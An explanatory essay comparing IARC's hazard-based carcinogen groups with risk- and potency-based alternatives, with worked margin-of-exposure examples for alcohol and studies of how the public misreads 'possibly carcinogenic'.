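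A programme that listed only agents posing a high risk to individuals would include the solvent but omit the contaminant. The contaminant probably wouldn't show up in cancer statistics either. Its 50,000 cases over 70 years come to about 700 a year, while the world had an estimated 10.1 million new cancer cases in 2000, according to *The Science and Practice of Carcinogen Identification and Evaluation* (Cogliano, Baan and colleagues, 2004).

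This is a good reason to keep an agent on the list even when the individual risk is small. It is a weaker reason for leaving risk out, because the calculation needs a figure for risk. Without the 1 in 10,000, nobody can tell whether the contaminant causes 50,000 cancers or five. A government can use IARC's list to decide which agents are worth the calculation, but someone still has to estimate the risk.

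### Exposure and extrapolation

Estimating risk requires knowing how much of the agent people take in. ChemSec, a non-profit that wants to keep hazard-based rules for chemicals, argued in 2016 that nobody can fully know how a substance is used, how it spreads and where the waste ends up. Food Packaging Forum's *Hazard- vs. risk-based chemicals management* quotes ChemSec's conclusion that a risk assessment "cannot be any better than the information we put into it".

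Even with perfect data on exposure, the risk at low doses may be unclear. Suppose the only people researchers have studied are workers who took in 100 units of the food contaminant and had an added lifetime risk of 1 in 100. The public takes in 1 unit. The public's risk then depends on the shape of the curve between zero and 100:

- If risk rises in proportion to dose, it is 1 in 10,000, which means 50,000 cancers among 500 million people.
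- If risk rises with the square of the dose, it is 1 in 1 million, which means 500 cancers.
- If doses below some threshold are harmless, and the threshold is above 1 unit, there are no cancers at all.

All three curves fit the data on the workers equally well. Studies at several doses would narrow the choice. Knowing the mechanism would too, since toxicologists generally assume that any dose of a chemical that damages DNA carries some risk. But the contaminant can cause cancer under all three curves.

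Governments deal with the gap in different ways, according to a background note in IARC's report on quantitative risk (2014). Some start from the highest dose at which a study found no appreciable risk. Others use a model to find the dose that produces a chosen small increase in risk. Regulators may then divide that dose by safety factors, for example to allow for children or for differences between rats and people. They may also draw a straight line from it down to zero and read off the dose that gives a risk of one in a million. Many countries combine these methods. To publish a single figure, IARC would have to choose among them, and a government with other conventions could reasonably reject the result.

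A hazard finding applies in more countries than a risk estimate does, because risk depends on exposure. In November 2025, for example, a Working Group put atrazine, a weedkiller that farmers use on corn, in Group 2A. A country that sprays atrazine every year has a different risk from one that hardly uses it, but each can use the finding without assembling its own panel to review the studies. This probably matters most for countries with few toxicologists. The finding alone is not enough for either country to decide how urgently to act.

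### Why IARC's advisers kept risk out of the meetings

In November 2013 IARC asked an Advisory Group whether the Monographs should include quantitative estimates of risk. The members advised against having Working Groups review other agencies' risk estimates, which they thought would distract from the main task. They also advised against having Working Groups routinely produce new estimates of how much disease an agent causes. IARC published their reasons the next year. More quantitative work would require either fewer agents per volume or more experts, and the members knew of no way to save effort elsewhere without lowering quality.

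This argument is mostly about time and money, and the same advisers wanted somebody to produce more risk estimates. They said it is difficult to set priorities in preventing cancer without estimates for individual communities. They encouraged Working Groups to summarize published figures, such as the number of extra cases a year, and to describe the uncertainty. They also encouraged IARC to promote estimates of the global cancer burden from Group 1 agents with good data and either widespread exposure or high potency. IARC would need at least one more scientist, an expert in estimating risk, for that work.

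So the case for keeping risk out of the meetings depends on another body assessing it. Gregory Hartl, a spokesman for the World Health Organization, told the Reuters journalist Kate Kelland that the WHO assesses the level of risk when IARC identifies a hazard (Kelland, *How the WHO's cancer agency confuses consumers*). The two bodies have not always coordinated well. In May 2017, IARC's Governing Council encouraged them to develop a standard procedure for communicating about hazard and risk, according to an IARC briefing (2018).

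IARC now does some of this explaining itself. In its November 2025 newsletter, it used smoking and processed meat to show how much risks can differ within Group 1. It added that effective prevention usually needs both hazard identification, to show what to look at, and information about risk, to guide practical decisions such as workplace exposure limits.

### Acting before the risk is known

In 2016 the toxicologist Alan Boobis and colleagues from universities, industry and regulators called hazard-based schemes like IARC's "outmoded" and argued for assessing risk instead. Dana Loomis and colleagues at IARC replied in a February 2017 letter, quoted in Food Packaging Forum's *IARC replies to critiques*. They accused Boobis's group of confusing the scientific evaluation of hazards with the political task of managing risk.

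Loomis and colleagues also pointed out that epidemiologists measure cancer in people at real-world exposures, so a hazard finding need not concern an unrealistic laboratory dose. This argument is strong for agents with sufficient evidence in humans but much weaker for an agent placed in Group 2B because of tumours in rats.

They called asking for a full risk assessment before taking action "a political stance, not a scientific one". They are right that science alone can't determine how long a government should wait. If the invented contaminant does its damage evenly over 70 years, a five-year assessment would allow about 3,500 cancers. If it turns out to be harmless at everyday doses, immediate restrictions would cost farmers and shoppers money with no benefit. A government has to decide which mistake it would rather risk, but deciding to act at once is just as political as deciding to wait.

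Delay can also benefit companies that sell the product, and ChemSec warns that they can call for more data to postpone a decision. Pearce, Blair and colleagues (2015) point out in *IARC Monographs* that tobacco and asbestos were both disputed for long periods before everyone accepted that they cause cancer. More than a hundred scientists signed that article, which is the fullest defence of the programme. Many had served on Working Groups, so they know the process well but are hardly neutral about it. None was on IARC's staff at the time, although one of them, Elisabete Weiderpass, later became its director.

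Boobis and colleagues replied that IARC's procedures had encouraged governments to go straight from naming a hazard to restricting it. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a US legal group that favours free enterprise, still makes a similar complaint about laws that require warnings regardless of exposure. Boobis's group conceded that IARC's scheme may have some value for poorly tested chemicals and lifestyle factors, but objected to its use on "data-rich" compounds that need regulatory approval. As the Food Packaging Forum notes, they didn't say who should decide which compounds those are.

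### What became of early classifications

An early warning is useful only if a fair share of the warnings turn out to be right. Pearce and colleagues say that IARC usually works at an early stage, when disagreement is unavoidable, and that some agents should be expected to move up and others down. Several well-known agents have done so:

| Agent | Earlier groups | Latest group | Main reason for the latest move |
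|---|---|---|---|
| Acrylonitrile | 2A (1987), 2B (1999) | 1 (2024) | Lung cancer in workers |
| PFOA | 2B (2014) | 1 (2023) | New animal and mechanistic evidence |
| Atrazine | 3 (1998) | 2A (2025) | Limited evidence of lymphoma in humans, with support from animals and mechanism |
| Coffee | 2B (1991) | 3 (2016) | Better studies did not confirm a link with bladder cancer |
| Saccharin | 2B (1987) | 3 (1998) | Bladder tumours in rats arise by a mechanism that does not operate in humans |

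Acrylonitrile is a weaker example of early warning than it first appears. IARC listed it decades before putting it in Group 1, but a Working Group moved it down in 1999 because newer studies of workers had not confirmed earlier signs of extra cancer. For the next 25 years, anyone who followed the changes would have thought the evidence was weakening. An Advisory Group gave the chemical, which is produced in large volumes, high priority for another review in 2020–2024 (IARC, 2024).

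IARC's 1991 classification of coffee was a false alarm. Some early studies had linked coffee to bladder cancer, but heavy coffee drinkers also tend to smoke, and the studies hadn't always properly accounted for smoking. Pearce and colleagues argue that a positive finding stimulates research while a negative one discourages it. If so, mistaken warnings are more likely to be corrected than mistaken reassurances. Coffee fits this pattern, although the correction took 25 years, a long delay for anyone who gave up coffee because of the classification.

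An IARC Working Group put saccharin and atrazine in Group 3 at the same meeting in 1998 because it judged that each caused tumours in rats by a mechanism that people lack. With saccharin, a precipitate forms in the rats' urine and irritates the bladder. Saccharin is still in Group 3, but a Working Group re-evaluated atrazine in 2025 and found limited evidence linking it to one subtype of non-Hodgkin lymphoma, along with sufficient evidence in animals.

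Five famous agents can't show how often IARC's early warnings are right. That would require following every agent that IARC first placed in Group 2A or 2B, including the obscure ones it has never reviewed again. The test also isn't independent, because later IARC Working Groups decide whether earlier ones were right. PFOA's move to Group 1 is disputed. *Understanding IARC's PFOA and PFOS carcinogenicity assessments* (2024) argues that the Working Group overstated the evidence and that the associations in humans are weak and inconsistent.

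The record is better in Group 1. By 2015 no Working Group had moved an agent out of it, even though IARC had recently re-reviewed the whole group. The known false alarms have come from Group 2, where IARC claims less certainty.

Early warning also depends on how often IARC reviews an agent. Its last two reviews of atrazine were 27 years apart, and its 2025 meeting on pesticides was the first in ten years. If Working Groups also had to estimate risk, these gaps would probably grow, as the 2013 advisers feared.

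### Whether IARC lists nearly everything

IARC can decline to clear an agent without calling it a hazard. Critics often object that it almost never clears anything, and Kelland reported that it had assessed 989 agents and found only one, an ingredient of nylon, "probably not" carcinogenic. But about half of the rest were in Group 3, where IARC draws no conclusion either way.

Pearce and colleagues responded to the charge of bias by counting the agents in each IARC group. The table compares their counts with current ones, which come from *Establishing environmental causes of childhood cancer* for Groups 1, 2A and 2B and from IARC's database for Group 3.

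| Group | 2015 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 114 (12%) | 135 (13%) |
| 2A | 69 (7%) | 98 (9%) |
| 2B | 283 (29%) | 329 (31%) |
| 3 | 504 (52%) | 498 (47%) |
| 4 | 1 (under 1%) | Merged into Group 3 |

In 2015 fewer than one in five agents were in Group 1 or 2A, and Pearce and colleagues concluded that this didn't suggest a process heavily biased towards finding carcinogens. Infante also cites the low share in *IARC Monographs Program and public health under siege by corporate interests*, a reply to the American Chemistry Council. The figures now support this defence less. IARC has since added about 90 agents to the list, yet Group 3 has shrunk, and more than half of all agents are now in Groups 1, 2A and 2B. At five meetings, on PFOA and PFOS; talc and acrylonitrile; three pesticides; three industrial chemicals; and three plasticizers, IARC put none of the 13 agents in Group 3. These meetings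 are only a sample, as IARC held others in the same years.

The way IARC chooses agents could explain this without any bias, because it picks agents that are already under suspicion. Jonathan Samet, who signed the Pearce defence and later led the published account of the revised Preamble, noted in his own 2015 reply to critics that IARC reviews an agent only after a preliminary search has found enough evidence to justify a review. The 2024 Advisory Group sorted its candidates into high, medium and no priority, according to Utrecht University's *IARC Monographs establish their priorities for carcinogenicity evaluations*. All three pesticides reviewed in 2025 had high priority. If the advisers choose well, most of the agents IARC reviews should end up in a hazard group.

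For the same reason, a low share of positive findings would not prove that IARC is unbiased. If only 5% of the agents it reviewed caused cancer in humans, 12% in Group 1 would be far too many. Nobody knows the true percentage, so the counts can't show whether IARC is biased.

Comparison with other agencies is more informative. Pearce and colleagues say that bodies such as the US National Toxicology Program and the European Chemicals Agency usually reach conclusions similar to IARC's. The most famous exception is glyphosate, which IARC considers probably carcinogenic and the European Food Safety Authority does not. Agreement between agencies is some evidence that IARC's panels have judged the studies sensibly, but weaker evidence that the studies are right, because the agencies draw on much of the same research.

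## The case for replacing the groups with measures of risk

IARC puts both processed meat and sulfur mustard, a chemical weapon, in Group 1. Boobis, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Classification schemes for carcinogenicity based on hazard-identification have become outmoded*, question how people should use that information, since they could conclude that they should avoid processed meat entirely or that sulfur mustard is acceptable in moderation. The ten authors want scientists to assess how much of an agent it takes to cause cancer, how it does so, and how much of it people take in. The same ten wrote two more papers, in 2021 and 2022, on what should replace schemes like IARC's.

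### Carcinogens and non-carcinogens

Boobis and colleagues trace these schemes to an assumption behind 1970s cancer policy, that chemicals divide cleanly into carcinogens and non-carcinogens. Many people then believed that industrial chemicals caused a large share of cancers. In 1955 Wilhelm Hueper of the US National Cancer Institute wrongly called these chemicals a far greater concern than smoking. Most of the carcinogens known at the time were potent and damaged DNA. If there were only a few such chemicals and industry could replace them, a list of names was enough and nobody needed to measure potency.

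Animal testing made this picture harder to believe. To detect weak carcinogens, laboratories dosed rats and mice for most of their lives with as much of a chemical as they could tolerate. About half of the chemicals tested, natural and synthetic, produced extra tumours. So did about 60% of the medicines tested, including statins and a common type of drug for stomach acid, although regulators consider them safe for patients. If "can cause cancer" means "can cause cancer in some animal at some dose", the phrase applies to so many substances that people learn very little from it.

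This is a good argument, but it is stronger against Group 2B than against Group 1. The figure of one half depends on which chemicals laboratories chose to test, and they had reason to pick ones they already suspected. Without other evidence, tumours in animals put an agent no higher than Group 2B. A law that banned every rodent carcinogen would have kept statins off the market, but IARC's list alone would not have.

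The paper also objects that IARC has left its categories unchanged since 1971. IARC counts ten updates to its Preamble between 1977 and 2019, and several gave more weight to mechanism, but none added potency, so the main objection still holds.

### The harm that labels may do

Boobis and colleagues blame hazard labels for several kinds of harm. News of a classification frightens people, and governments then spend money reassuring them. Companies drop useful products, sometimes for substitutes that nobody has studied as well. Scientists keep researching a chemical long after regulators have dealt with it. And if the top category fills up with agents that pose little danger, people may stop respecting it and take less care with the dangerous ones.

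All of this is plausible, but the paper has little evidence of how often it happens or how much harm it does. It cites alarming headlines about glyphosate, but no estimate of money lost or products withdrawn. Its example of wasted research is the more than 90 papers on chloroform and cancer published since a positive animal test in 1976. But one of those, from 2010, is the kind of study a risk assessment needs. It looked at how chloroform builds up in rats that inhale and swallow it, in order to relate the old high-dose result to the way people encounter the chemical.

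The paper also says, wrongly, that the warning flags "are never removed". IARC moved saccharin to Group 3 in 1998 and coffee in 2016.

### How to measure potency

Toxicologists usually measure potency by giving groups of animals different doses and working out which dose produces a set increase in tumours. There are three common measures:

- The *TD50* is the daily dose that gives tumours to half of the animals.
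- The *T25* is the daily dose that gives tumours to a quarter of them, not counting tumours they would have had anyway.
- The *benchmark dose* comes from fitting a curve to the results and reading off the dose for a chosen small increase, usually between 1% and 10%.

The smaller the dose needed to cause tumours, the more potent the carcinogen. According to Boobis and colleagues, agents in one category can differ in potency by a factor of ten million. If the weakest caused tumours at a gram a day, the most potent would do so at a tenth of a microgram. Doe, Boobis and colleagues (2021) point out in *The codification of hazard and its impact on the hazard versus risk* that official European guidance gives a wider range, up to a factor of a billion.

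The *margin of exposure* also accounts for how much people take in. It is the benchmark dose (strictly, the low end of its confidence interval) divided by the dose people get. If the margin is 1,000, people take in a thousandth of the dose that caused a measurable effect in the study, so a smaller margin is more worrying. Assessors often want a margin of at least 10,000 for a carcinogen that damages DNA. For other substances, 100 may be enough, according to *Is There a Need for Alcohol Policy to Mitigate Metal Contamination*, a study of fruit spirits.

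### Two Group 1 agents in one drink

Alcoholic drinks are a convenient test because they contain several IARC carcinogens. *Margin of Exposure Analyses and Overall Toxic Effects of Alcohol* (Okaru and Lachenmeier, 2021) lists both ethanol (the alcohol itself) and acetaldehyde (which occurs in drinks in small amounts) as Group 1 agents.

Four standard drinks a day, at 13.6 grams of ethanol each, contain 54.4 grams, or about 907 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for someone who weighs 60 kilograms. Okaru and Lachenmeier give a margin of 0.8 for ethanol, so the benchmark dose must be about 725 milligrams per kilogram (0.8 × 907). For acetaldehyde, they give an average intake of 0.112 milligrams per kilogram and a margin of 498, which implies a benchmark dose of about 56 milligrams per kilogram.

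| | Ethanol | Acetaldehyde |
|---|---|---|
| IARC group | 1 | 1 |
| Benchmark dose (mg per kg per day) | 725 | 56 |
| Intake (mg per kg per day) | 907 | 0.112 |
| Margin of exposure | 0.8 | 498 |

Milligram for milligram, acetaldehyde is about 13 times as potent as ethanol. But the drinker takes in about 8,000 times as much ethanol as acetaldehyde, so ethanol's margin of exposure is more than 600 times smaller. If both benchmark doses correspond to a 10% increase in tumours, and risk rises in proportion to dose, the added risk is about 1 in 8 for ethanol and 1 in 5,000 for acetaldehyde.

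The "1 in 8" figure depends on both of those assumptions and on a deliberately cautious benchmark dose, so it can't serve as a forecast for drinkers. The gap between the two agents is more reliable than either figure, though it may be too small. The acetaldehyde intake is an average rather than the intake from four drinks, for which Okaru and Lachenmeier put the margin between 1,000 and 10,000. The calculation also covers only the acetaldehyde already in the drink. The acetaldehyde that the body makes from ethanol counts toward ethanol's risk.

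Formaldehyde, also in Group 1, has an average margin above 10,000 at four drinks a day. Ethyl carbamate is only in Group 2A, but its smaller margin, between 1,000 and 10,000, makes it the greater concern at these doses.

The same data show why it would be hard to print a risk next to each agent on IARC's list. Aflatoxin B1, a mould toxin, has an average margin of 36 in badly contaminated home-brewed beer from Kenya. Commercial beer contains on average about 1,750 times less aflatoxin, so drinking the same amount of beer would give a margin of roughly 63,000. The margin can also vary widely for one type of drink in one country. In *Cancer risk assessment of ethyl carbamate in alcoholic beverages from Brazil*, the margin for ethyl carbamate in the sugar-cane spirit cachaça is about 5,100 at the mean exposure and 1,400 at the 95th percentile.

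### Mode of action and thresholds

Two agents that are equally potent in rats may pose different dangers to people, because they may differ in their *mode of action*, the chain of biological events that leads from the agent to the tumour. Boobis and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent. Some damage DNA directly, and regulators presume that no dose of these is entirely safe. Others cause cancer only at doses high enough to injure tissue, which must then keep regrowing, so there may be a dose below which they don't cause cancer. The third kind causes tumours in rodents by a mechanism that people don't have.

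The UK's Committee on Carcinogenicity recommends keeping exposure to the first kind as low as reasonably possible, setting a safe limit for the second, and regulating the third only for harms other than the tumours. IARC's table accounts for the third kind, as saccharin shows, but has no column for a threshold.

Whether an exposure looks acceptable can depend on the substance's mode of action. Acetaldehyde damages DNA, so its margin of exposure of 498 is far below the usual threshold of 10,000. If it caused cancer only by injuring tissue, the threshold would be 100, and regulators might see no problem.

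Thresholds are hard to prove, however. If none of 50 rats gets a tumour at a low dose, the true risk at that dose could still be as high as about 6%. Even with more rats, no practical experiment could rule out a risk of 1 in 100,000. The case for a threshold therefore has to come from understanding how the substance causes cancer. People also vary more than laboratory rats and may already have other exposures that affect the same organ, so a dose below the threshold for most people could be above it for some.

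The dispute is sharpest over chemicals that damage genetic material. Doe and colleagues cite research supporting thresholds for some of them, such as chemicals that attack the proteins a cell uses to divide. The European Union's committee on workplace limits was more cautious. It had a separate class for DNA-damaging carcinogens that might have a threshold but lacked enough evidence for one, and by default it assumed that their risk falls in a straight line to zero as exposure falls to zero.

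Doe and colleagues' case is stronger than they suggest, because potency matters whether or not a carcinogen has a threshold. They argue that a yes-or-no list would make scientific sense only if no safe dose could be found, because all carcinogens would then count as equally hazardous. But two carcinogens without thresholds can still differ a millionfold in how many cancers a milligram causes.

### Three levels of coding a hazard

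A full set of toxicity tests produces thousands of results, and someone has to summarize them before a regulator can use them. Doe and colleagues (2021) describe three levels at which to do this.

| Level | Result | Example | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes or no | Carcinogen or non-carcinogen | Potency, severity and thresholds |
| 2 | A few bands, typically three to five | Corrosive, severe, moderate or no skin irritation | Differences within each band |
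| 3 | A dose on a continuous scale | Acceptable daily intake: how much of a food additive people can consume every day for life without appreciable risk | The shape of the dose-response curve and the judgments behind the safety factors |

IARC's four groups look like Level 2, but critics place them at Level 1 because they grade the evidence and not the hazard. IARC's defenders reply that IARC never claimed the groups ranked potency. The two sides agree about what the groups mean but disagree about whether such a list is still worth having.

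Doe and colleagues also think that having only two categories makes disputes worse. When a "yes" can lead to a ban, each side collects evidence for its position as if for a trial. With more categories, less depends on each decision.

Sorting carcinogens into bands can still group agents of very different potency. European guidelines already sort them by T25, mainly to set limits on how much of a carcinogen a product may contain. High potency means a T25 below 1 milligram per kilogram a day, low potency means above 100, and medium is everything between. Doe and colleagues call this a ready-made solution. But if potency covers seven orders of magnitude, the medium band covers only two of them. The other five fall in the high and low bands, so at least one of those bands must contain agents whose potencies differ more than a hundredfold.

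### The proposed replacement

In *A new approach to the classification of carcinogenicity*, Doe, Boobis and colleagues (2022) combine potency bands with mode of action to produce three categories, A, B and C. They base potency on the dose at which cancer, or an effect that predicts it, begins to increase. An agent acts *directly* if it causes mutations, *indirectly* if it speeds up some other step towards cancer (for instance, by making cells divide more often), and *through toxicity* if it first has to injure the tissue.

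| Potency | Direct | Indirect | Through toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (below 1 mg per kg per day) | A | A | B |
| Medium (1 to 100) | A | B | C |
| Low (above 100) | B | C | C |

Regulators would place strict controls on Category A agents, possibly including bans. For Category B, they would set an exposure limit based on whichever effect leads to the cancer. For Category C, they would set a limit based on the agent's ordinary toxicity, on the view that preventing the injury also prevents the cancer.

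The authors tried the scheme on nine examples, which they describe as illustrations and not as definitive evaluations. Five of them show how it differs from IARC's:

| Agent | IARC group | Proposed category | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aflatoxin B1 | 1 | A | Direct, high potency |
| Trichloroethylene (a solvent) | 1 | B | Treated as direct, low potency |
| Benz[a]anthracene (found in soot) | 2B | A | Direct, high potency |
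| Ochratoxin A (a mould toxin) | 2B | B | Through kidney damage, high potency |
| Titanium dioxide dust | 2B | C | Through lung inflammation, medium potency |

They question why IARC puts benz[a]anthracene, a potent mutagen, in the same group as titanium dioxide, which is practically inert. Anyone choosing which of the two to handle would learn more from the proposed ratings, A for benz[a]anthracene and C for titanium dioxide, than from IARC's 2B for both. They also object that IARC separates benz[a]anthracene from aflatoxin. But there is evidence that aflatoxin causes cancer in people, while the evidence they cite for benz[a]anthracene comes from mice. The proposal would rate both A, which conveys their potency but hides this difference in the evidence.

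Disputes would also continue, but over a substance's mode of action. Scientists disagree about whether ochratoxin A damages DNA. The exercise placed it in B on the assumption that it doesn't, and it would move to A if it does. The evidence on trichloroethylene conflicts too. It was placed in B because direct damage to DNA couldn't be ruled out, and it would drop to C if it turned out not to damage DNA. A company with a product near one of these boundaries would have as much reason to dispute the mode of action as it now has to dispute the group.

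The scheme also contains no measure of exposure, so it still classifies hazards, despite the arguments for assessing risk. With the benchmark doses above, acetaldehyde would have medium potency and, since it damages DNA, would go into Category A. Ethanol would have low potency and could go no higher than B. Yet Okaru and Lachenmeier find that everything else in alcoholic drinks, including acetaldehyde, adds less than 1% to ethanol's harm. The exposure limit for Category B should show how far drinkers exceed it, but someone who saw only the letters would worry more about acetaldehyde than ethanol.

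The proposal would not help with processed meat either. Boobis's group designed it for chemicals that laboratories can test one at a time, and it does not obviously apply to diets, jobs or smoking. The group sees some possible value in IARC's scheme for lifestyle factors, so processed meat would presumably stay in Group 1 with tobacco.

### Who would run it, and on what data

In 2016 Boobis and colleagues called for an international initiative to agree on a standard method, building on the World Health Organization's framework for analysing modes of action. They said IARC-style lists could serve as an early warning if the reviews were quick, came before the full risk assessment and were treated as preliminary. The 2022 paper doesn't name a body to run the new categories. Regulators are the most likely candidates because they receive much of the data.

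European classification committees receive much unpublished company data, whereas IARC relies on public data, according to *A modular strategy for the testing and assessment of non-genotoxic carcinogens* (2024). A scheme run by regulators could therefore use more studies, but its conclusions would be harder for outsiders to check. The European process is also slow and expensive, and the committees haven't yet assessed every substance of concern.

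The necessary data don't exist for many agents. The 2024 paper notes that information on how carcinogens act without damaging DNA is scarce, because regulators have approved few methods of testing for it. Doe and colleagues hope to fill the gaps with short animal studies and laboratory tests on cells, and to convert the concentration that affects a cell into a dose for a person. They also need default rules for agents that act in unknown ways. For example, dichloroethane causes tumours in organs that show no other sign of damage, and they put it in the indirect column as a precaution.

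### The authors' interests

One of the ten authors, Douglas Wolf, works for the pesticide maker Syngenta. The others are academics or consultants, and four of them are retired from the US Environmental Protection Agency. The 2016 paper states that the work received no specific funding from public, commercial or non-profit agencies and that the views are the authors' own. It also lists the committees and organizations they have served. Two of the ten list IARC, and nine list the International Life Sciences Institute, a research body whose members include companies. The paper doesn't list the consultants' clients.

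The timing was also political, since the commentary appeared weeks after a committee of the US House of Representatives announced a briefing on IARC's American funding, as Chemistry World reported. None of this makes the potency figures wrong, but it is a better reason for caution about the claims of wasted money and lost products. The commentary offers little evidence for those claims, and companies have the most to gain from them.

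### Potency in newer schemes

Since 2024, researchers have tested several ways of adding potency to hazard classes, though mostly not for cancer. In *Framework for classifying chemicals for repeat dose toxicity using NAMs*, Doe, Botham and colleagues (2025) sorted 12 chemicals into high, medium and low concern using computer models and cell tests instead of animals, but did not try to classify carcinogenicity. Most of the authors work for companies, including Syngenta, BASF and Dow. The computer models put none of the 12 in the lowest level, although conventional animal data suggested that four belonged there. One of those four was safrole, a flavouring compound that IARC lists in Group 2B, so a chemical of low concern for general toxicity can still be a possible carcinogen.

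Another 2025 study, *Advancing quantitative hazard banding using expanded probabilistic reference doses*, compared potency bands for hormone-like activity with official hazard labels on 865 substances. Substances in the more hazardous bands were more likely to carry a cancer warning. That is encouraging, but the warnings reflect strength of evidence, so the result doesn't show that the bands predict how much cancer a substance causes.

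Drug regulators already use potency to set limits on carcinogenic impurities in medicines, according to *Guidelines for the assessment and control of mutagenic impurities in pharmaceuticals* (2025). They base the acceptable intake of an impurity with good cancer data on its TD50. If risk is proportional to dose, a dose 50,000 times below the TD50 carries a risk of 1 in 100,000. A mutagenic impurity without adequate cancer data gets a default limit of 1.5 micrograms a day. If there are no data, the manufacturer starts with a computer prediction and can then run a laboratory test or accept the default.

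These rules make up for missing data with worst-case assumptions until someone does the tests. They also apply to an unusually easy case, because the manufacturer knows how many pills a patient takes and can measure the impurity in each one. Nobody has comparable figures for a weedkiller or a contaminant in food.

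## The case for keeping the groups and explaining them better

Boobis and colleagues want to replace IARC's groups partly because people misread them. Announcing the groups differently might be enough. In *Processed Meats, Cancer, and Risk Communication*, Peter Sandman (2016) finds no fault with IARC's scientific summary, but argues that the press release left a false impression of the danger. Sandman is a risk communication specialist who has advised companies for decades. He drafted the essay soon after IARC's announcement in October 2015 and posted it, unfinished, the following June.

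### Two questions that readers mix up

IARC's groups show how sure it is that an agent causes cancer, but readers take them to show how dangerous the agent is. Sandman compares this to the common mistake of confusing how certain a statistical result is with how large the effect is. A very large study can establish a tiny effect almost beyond doubt, and a small study can leave scientists unsure about a big one. He grants that certainty and size are loosely connected, since big effects are easier to detect. Readers therefore have some reason to assume that a well-proven carcinogen is a dangerous one.

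Readers' confusion is also understandable because people normally argue about how certain a risk is only when the risk matters, and they don't call the press to announce that they are nearly certain of a trivial one. Sandman thinks reporters assumed that IARC wouldn't have contacted them unless processed meat were a big problem. If he is right, better wording may not be enough, because a reader could understand every sentence of a press release and still be alarmed that IARC had issued one.

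Sandman also accuses IARC of doing this on purpose, saying the release was "written to be misunderstood". His main evidence is that two question-and-answer documents, linked at the bottom of the release, explain the distinction four times, while the release itself never does. This shows that IARC knew the distinction and put the explanation where few people would read it, but not that it meant to mislead. The release also quotes the head of the Monographs programme as saying that the risk to an individual is small, which would be odd in a text meant to frighten people.

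He does identify a plausible motive for confusing announcements. A clearly explained change in the quality of the evidence is "hardly a story at all", so a confusing announcement brings a health warning to many more people than a clear one would. IARC may not have reasoned this way, but it does face a trade-off, because clearer releases could well get less coverage.

Sandman's evidence about the public is thinner. He read many news stories and found none that got the key facts flatly wrong. More reporters complained that the announcement was misleading than seemed misled by it. He still believes most readers came away thinking the risk was large, even from stories that explicitly denied it, but he had no data from readers and admits in his notes that he doesn't know what effect the careful stories had.

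### What IARC could do differently

Sandman's essay contains several practical suggestions for a press release:

- State the distinction in the release itself, about the agent in question: IARC is sure that it causes some cancer and is not saying how much.
- Give the absolute risk whenever the release gives a relative one.
- Translate doses into amounts that people recognize.
- Compare the agent with one risk that is clearly bigger and one that is clearly smaller.
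- Otherwise, leave the size of the risk out altogether.

In *Do people understand IARC's 2B categorization of RF fields from cell phones?*, Wiedemann, Boerner and Repacholi (2014) recommend explaining words such as "possibly" with numbers and presenting the arguments for and against a classification. They also want IARC to tell readers who made the decision, why, and what follows from it. Brynskog and colleagues mention plain language and visual aids, and advise against calling people's beliefs "myths" when scientists haven't settled the matter.

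IARC could adopt some of these suggestions immediately, but others conflict with its rules. It cannot put a number on "possibly" because the word has no quantitative significance under its current Preamble. Comparing the sizes of risks requires risk estimates, which IARC mostly leaves to other bodies.

### The 2011 classification of mobile-phone radiation

Most experiments on how people read the groups use a single announcement, the 2011 classification of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields, which include the radio waves that mobile phones emit. In May of that year, a Working Group of 31 scientists from 14 countries met in Lyon and put the fields in Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic" (IARC, 2011). According to Kenneth Foster of the University of Pennsylvania, the group found limited evidence of an increase in glioma, a type of brain tumour, among users of wireless phones, and inadequate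 evidence on other brain tumours.

An important source was Interphone, a study in 13 countries. It found no increase in glioma overall but a 40% increase among the heaviest phone users. According to the study, bias and error prevented a causal interpretation. Brynskog and colleagues note that a large study that followed phone users over time has since found no association with brain tumours.

Newspapers tried to explain Group 2B by naming other things in it. They had 266 to choose from, most of them chemicals that few readers would recognize. *Spinning mobile phones*, an article on the University of Cambridge website Understanding Uncertainty, compares their choices. The Sun and the Daily Express picked exhaust fumes and the insecticide DDT. The Guardian picked talcum powder and working in a dry cleaner's. The Times reported in a headline that the cancer risk from phones was "at coffee level".

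All of these agents were in Group 2B, but the comparisons made phones sound either sinister or harmless, depending on the newspaper. The Times headline also presented a grade for evidence as a level of risk, which is the mistake Sandman describes. He recommends comparisons with risks of known size. Naming other members of the same group doesn't show readers how large a risk is, and it makes the confusion worse.

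### What students made of "40%"

In April 2012, Wiedemann, Boerner and Repacholi invited all 27,000 students at the University of Innsbruck in Austria to take an online survey, and 2,013 did. The students read an extract from IARC's release. According to the extract, the fields were possibly carcinogenic, IARC had not quantified the risk, and one study had found a 40% higher risk of glioma in people who used their phones for 30 minutes a day over ten years.

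The researchers then asked what a 40% increase means. The options were 1 in 4, 4 in 10, 4 in 100, 1 in 40 and a number greater than zero. Most students chose 4 in 10. About 10% chose "greater than zero", which the researchers counted as correct because the extract gave no baseline rate.

Anyone who believed "4 in 10" greatly overestimated the risk. About 4.7 adults in 100,000 develop glioma each year, so a 40% increase would add about 1.9 cases per 100,000 each year. Even if that increase lasted for 50 years, it would add roughly 1 case per 1,000 people, whereas "4 in 10" would mean 400.

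Still, the question probably makes the students look worse than they were. All five options were numbers greater than zero, and none was "the text doesn't say". A student who knew that the answer depended on the baseline could easily have missed the one option that was supposed to express this. The question also tests whether people can tell relative risk from absolute risk, so someone could get it wrong and still know that "possibly carcinogenic" describes the evidence.

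The researchers report that most students also misunderstood what the release meant about the probability that phones cause cancer. Those answers are hard to mark right or wrong, because IARC attaches no probability to "possibly". Because all the students read the same extract, the survey can't show whether a different text would have worked better.

The letter drew angry responses. *'Letter to the Editor' of the Bioelectromagnetics journal* (2014), a blog post by the phone-radiation researcher Dariusz Leszczynski, calls it a clear attempt to discredit IARC's experts. The letter does go well beyond the survey, for instance by suggesting that IARC choose Working Group members from outside the field. But another hostile blogger conceded that most laypeople don't understand either "possibly carcinogenic" or "40% risk increase".

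### Telling readers that it is only a hazard

*Framing effects in risk communication messages* (Freudenstein, Croft and colleagues, 2020) reports the online experiment that comes closest to testing Sandman's main remedy. One group of participants read IARC's original press release on phones. A second group read it with added passages that described IARC's evaluation as a risk assessment, and a third with passages that described it as hazard identification. The researchers asked participants what kind of assessment they thought IARC had made and how risky they thought the electromagnetic fields were.

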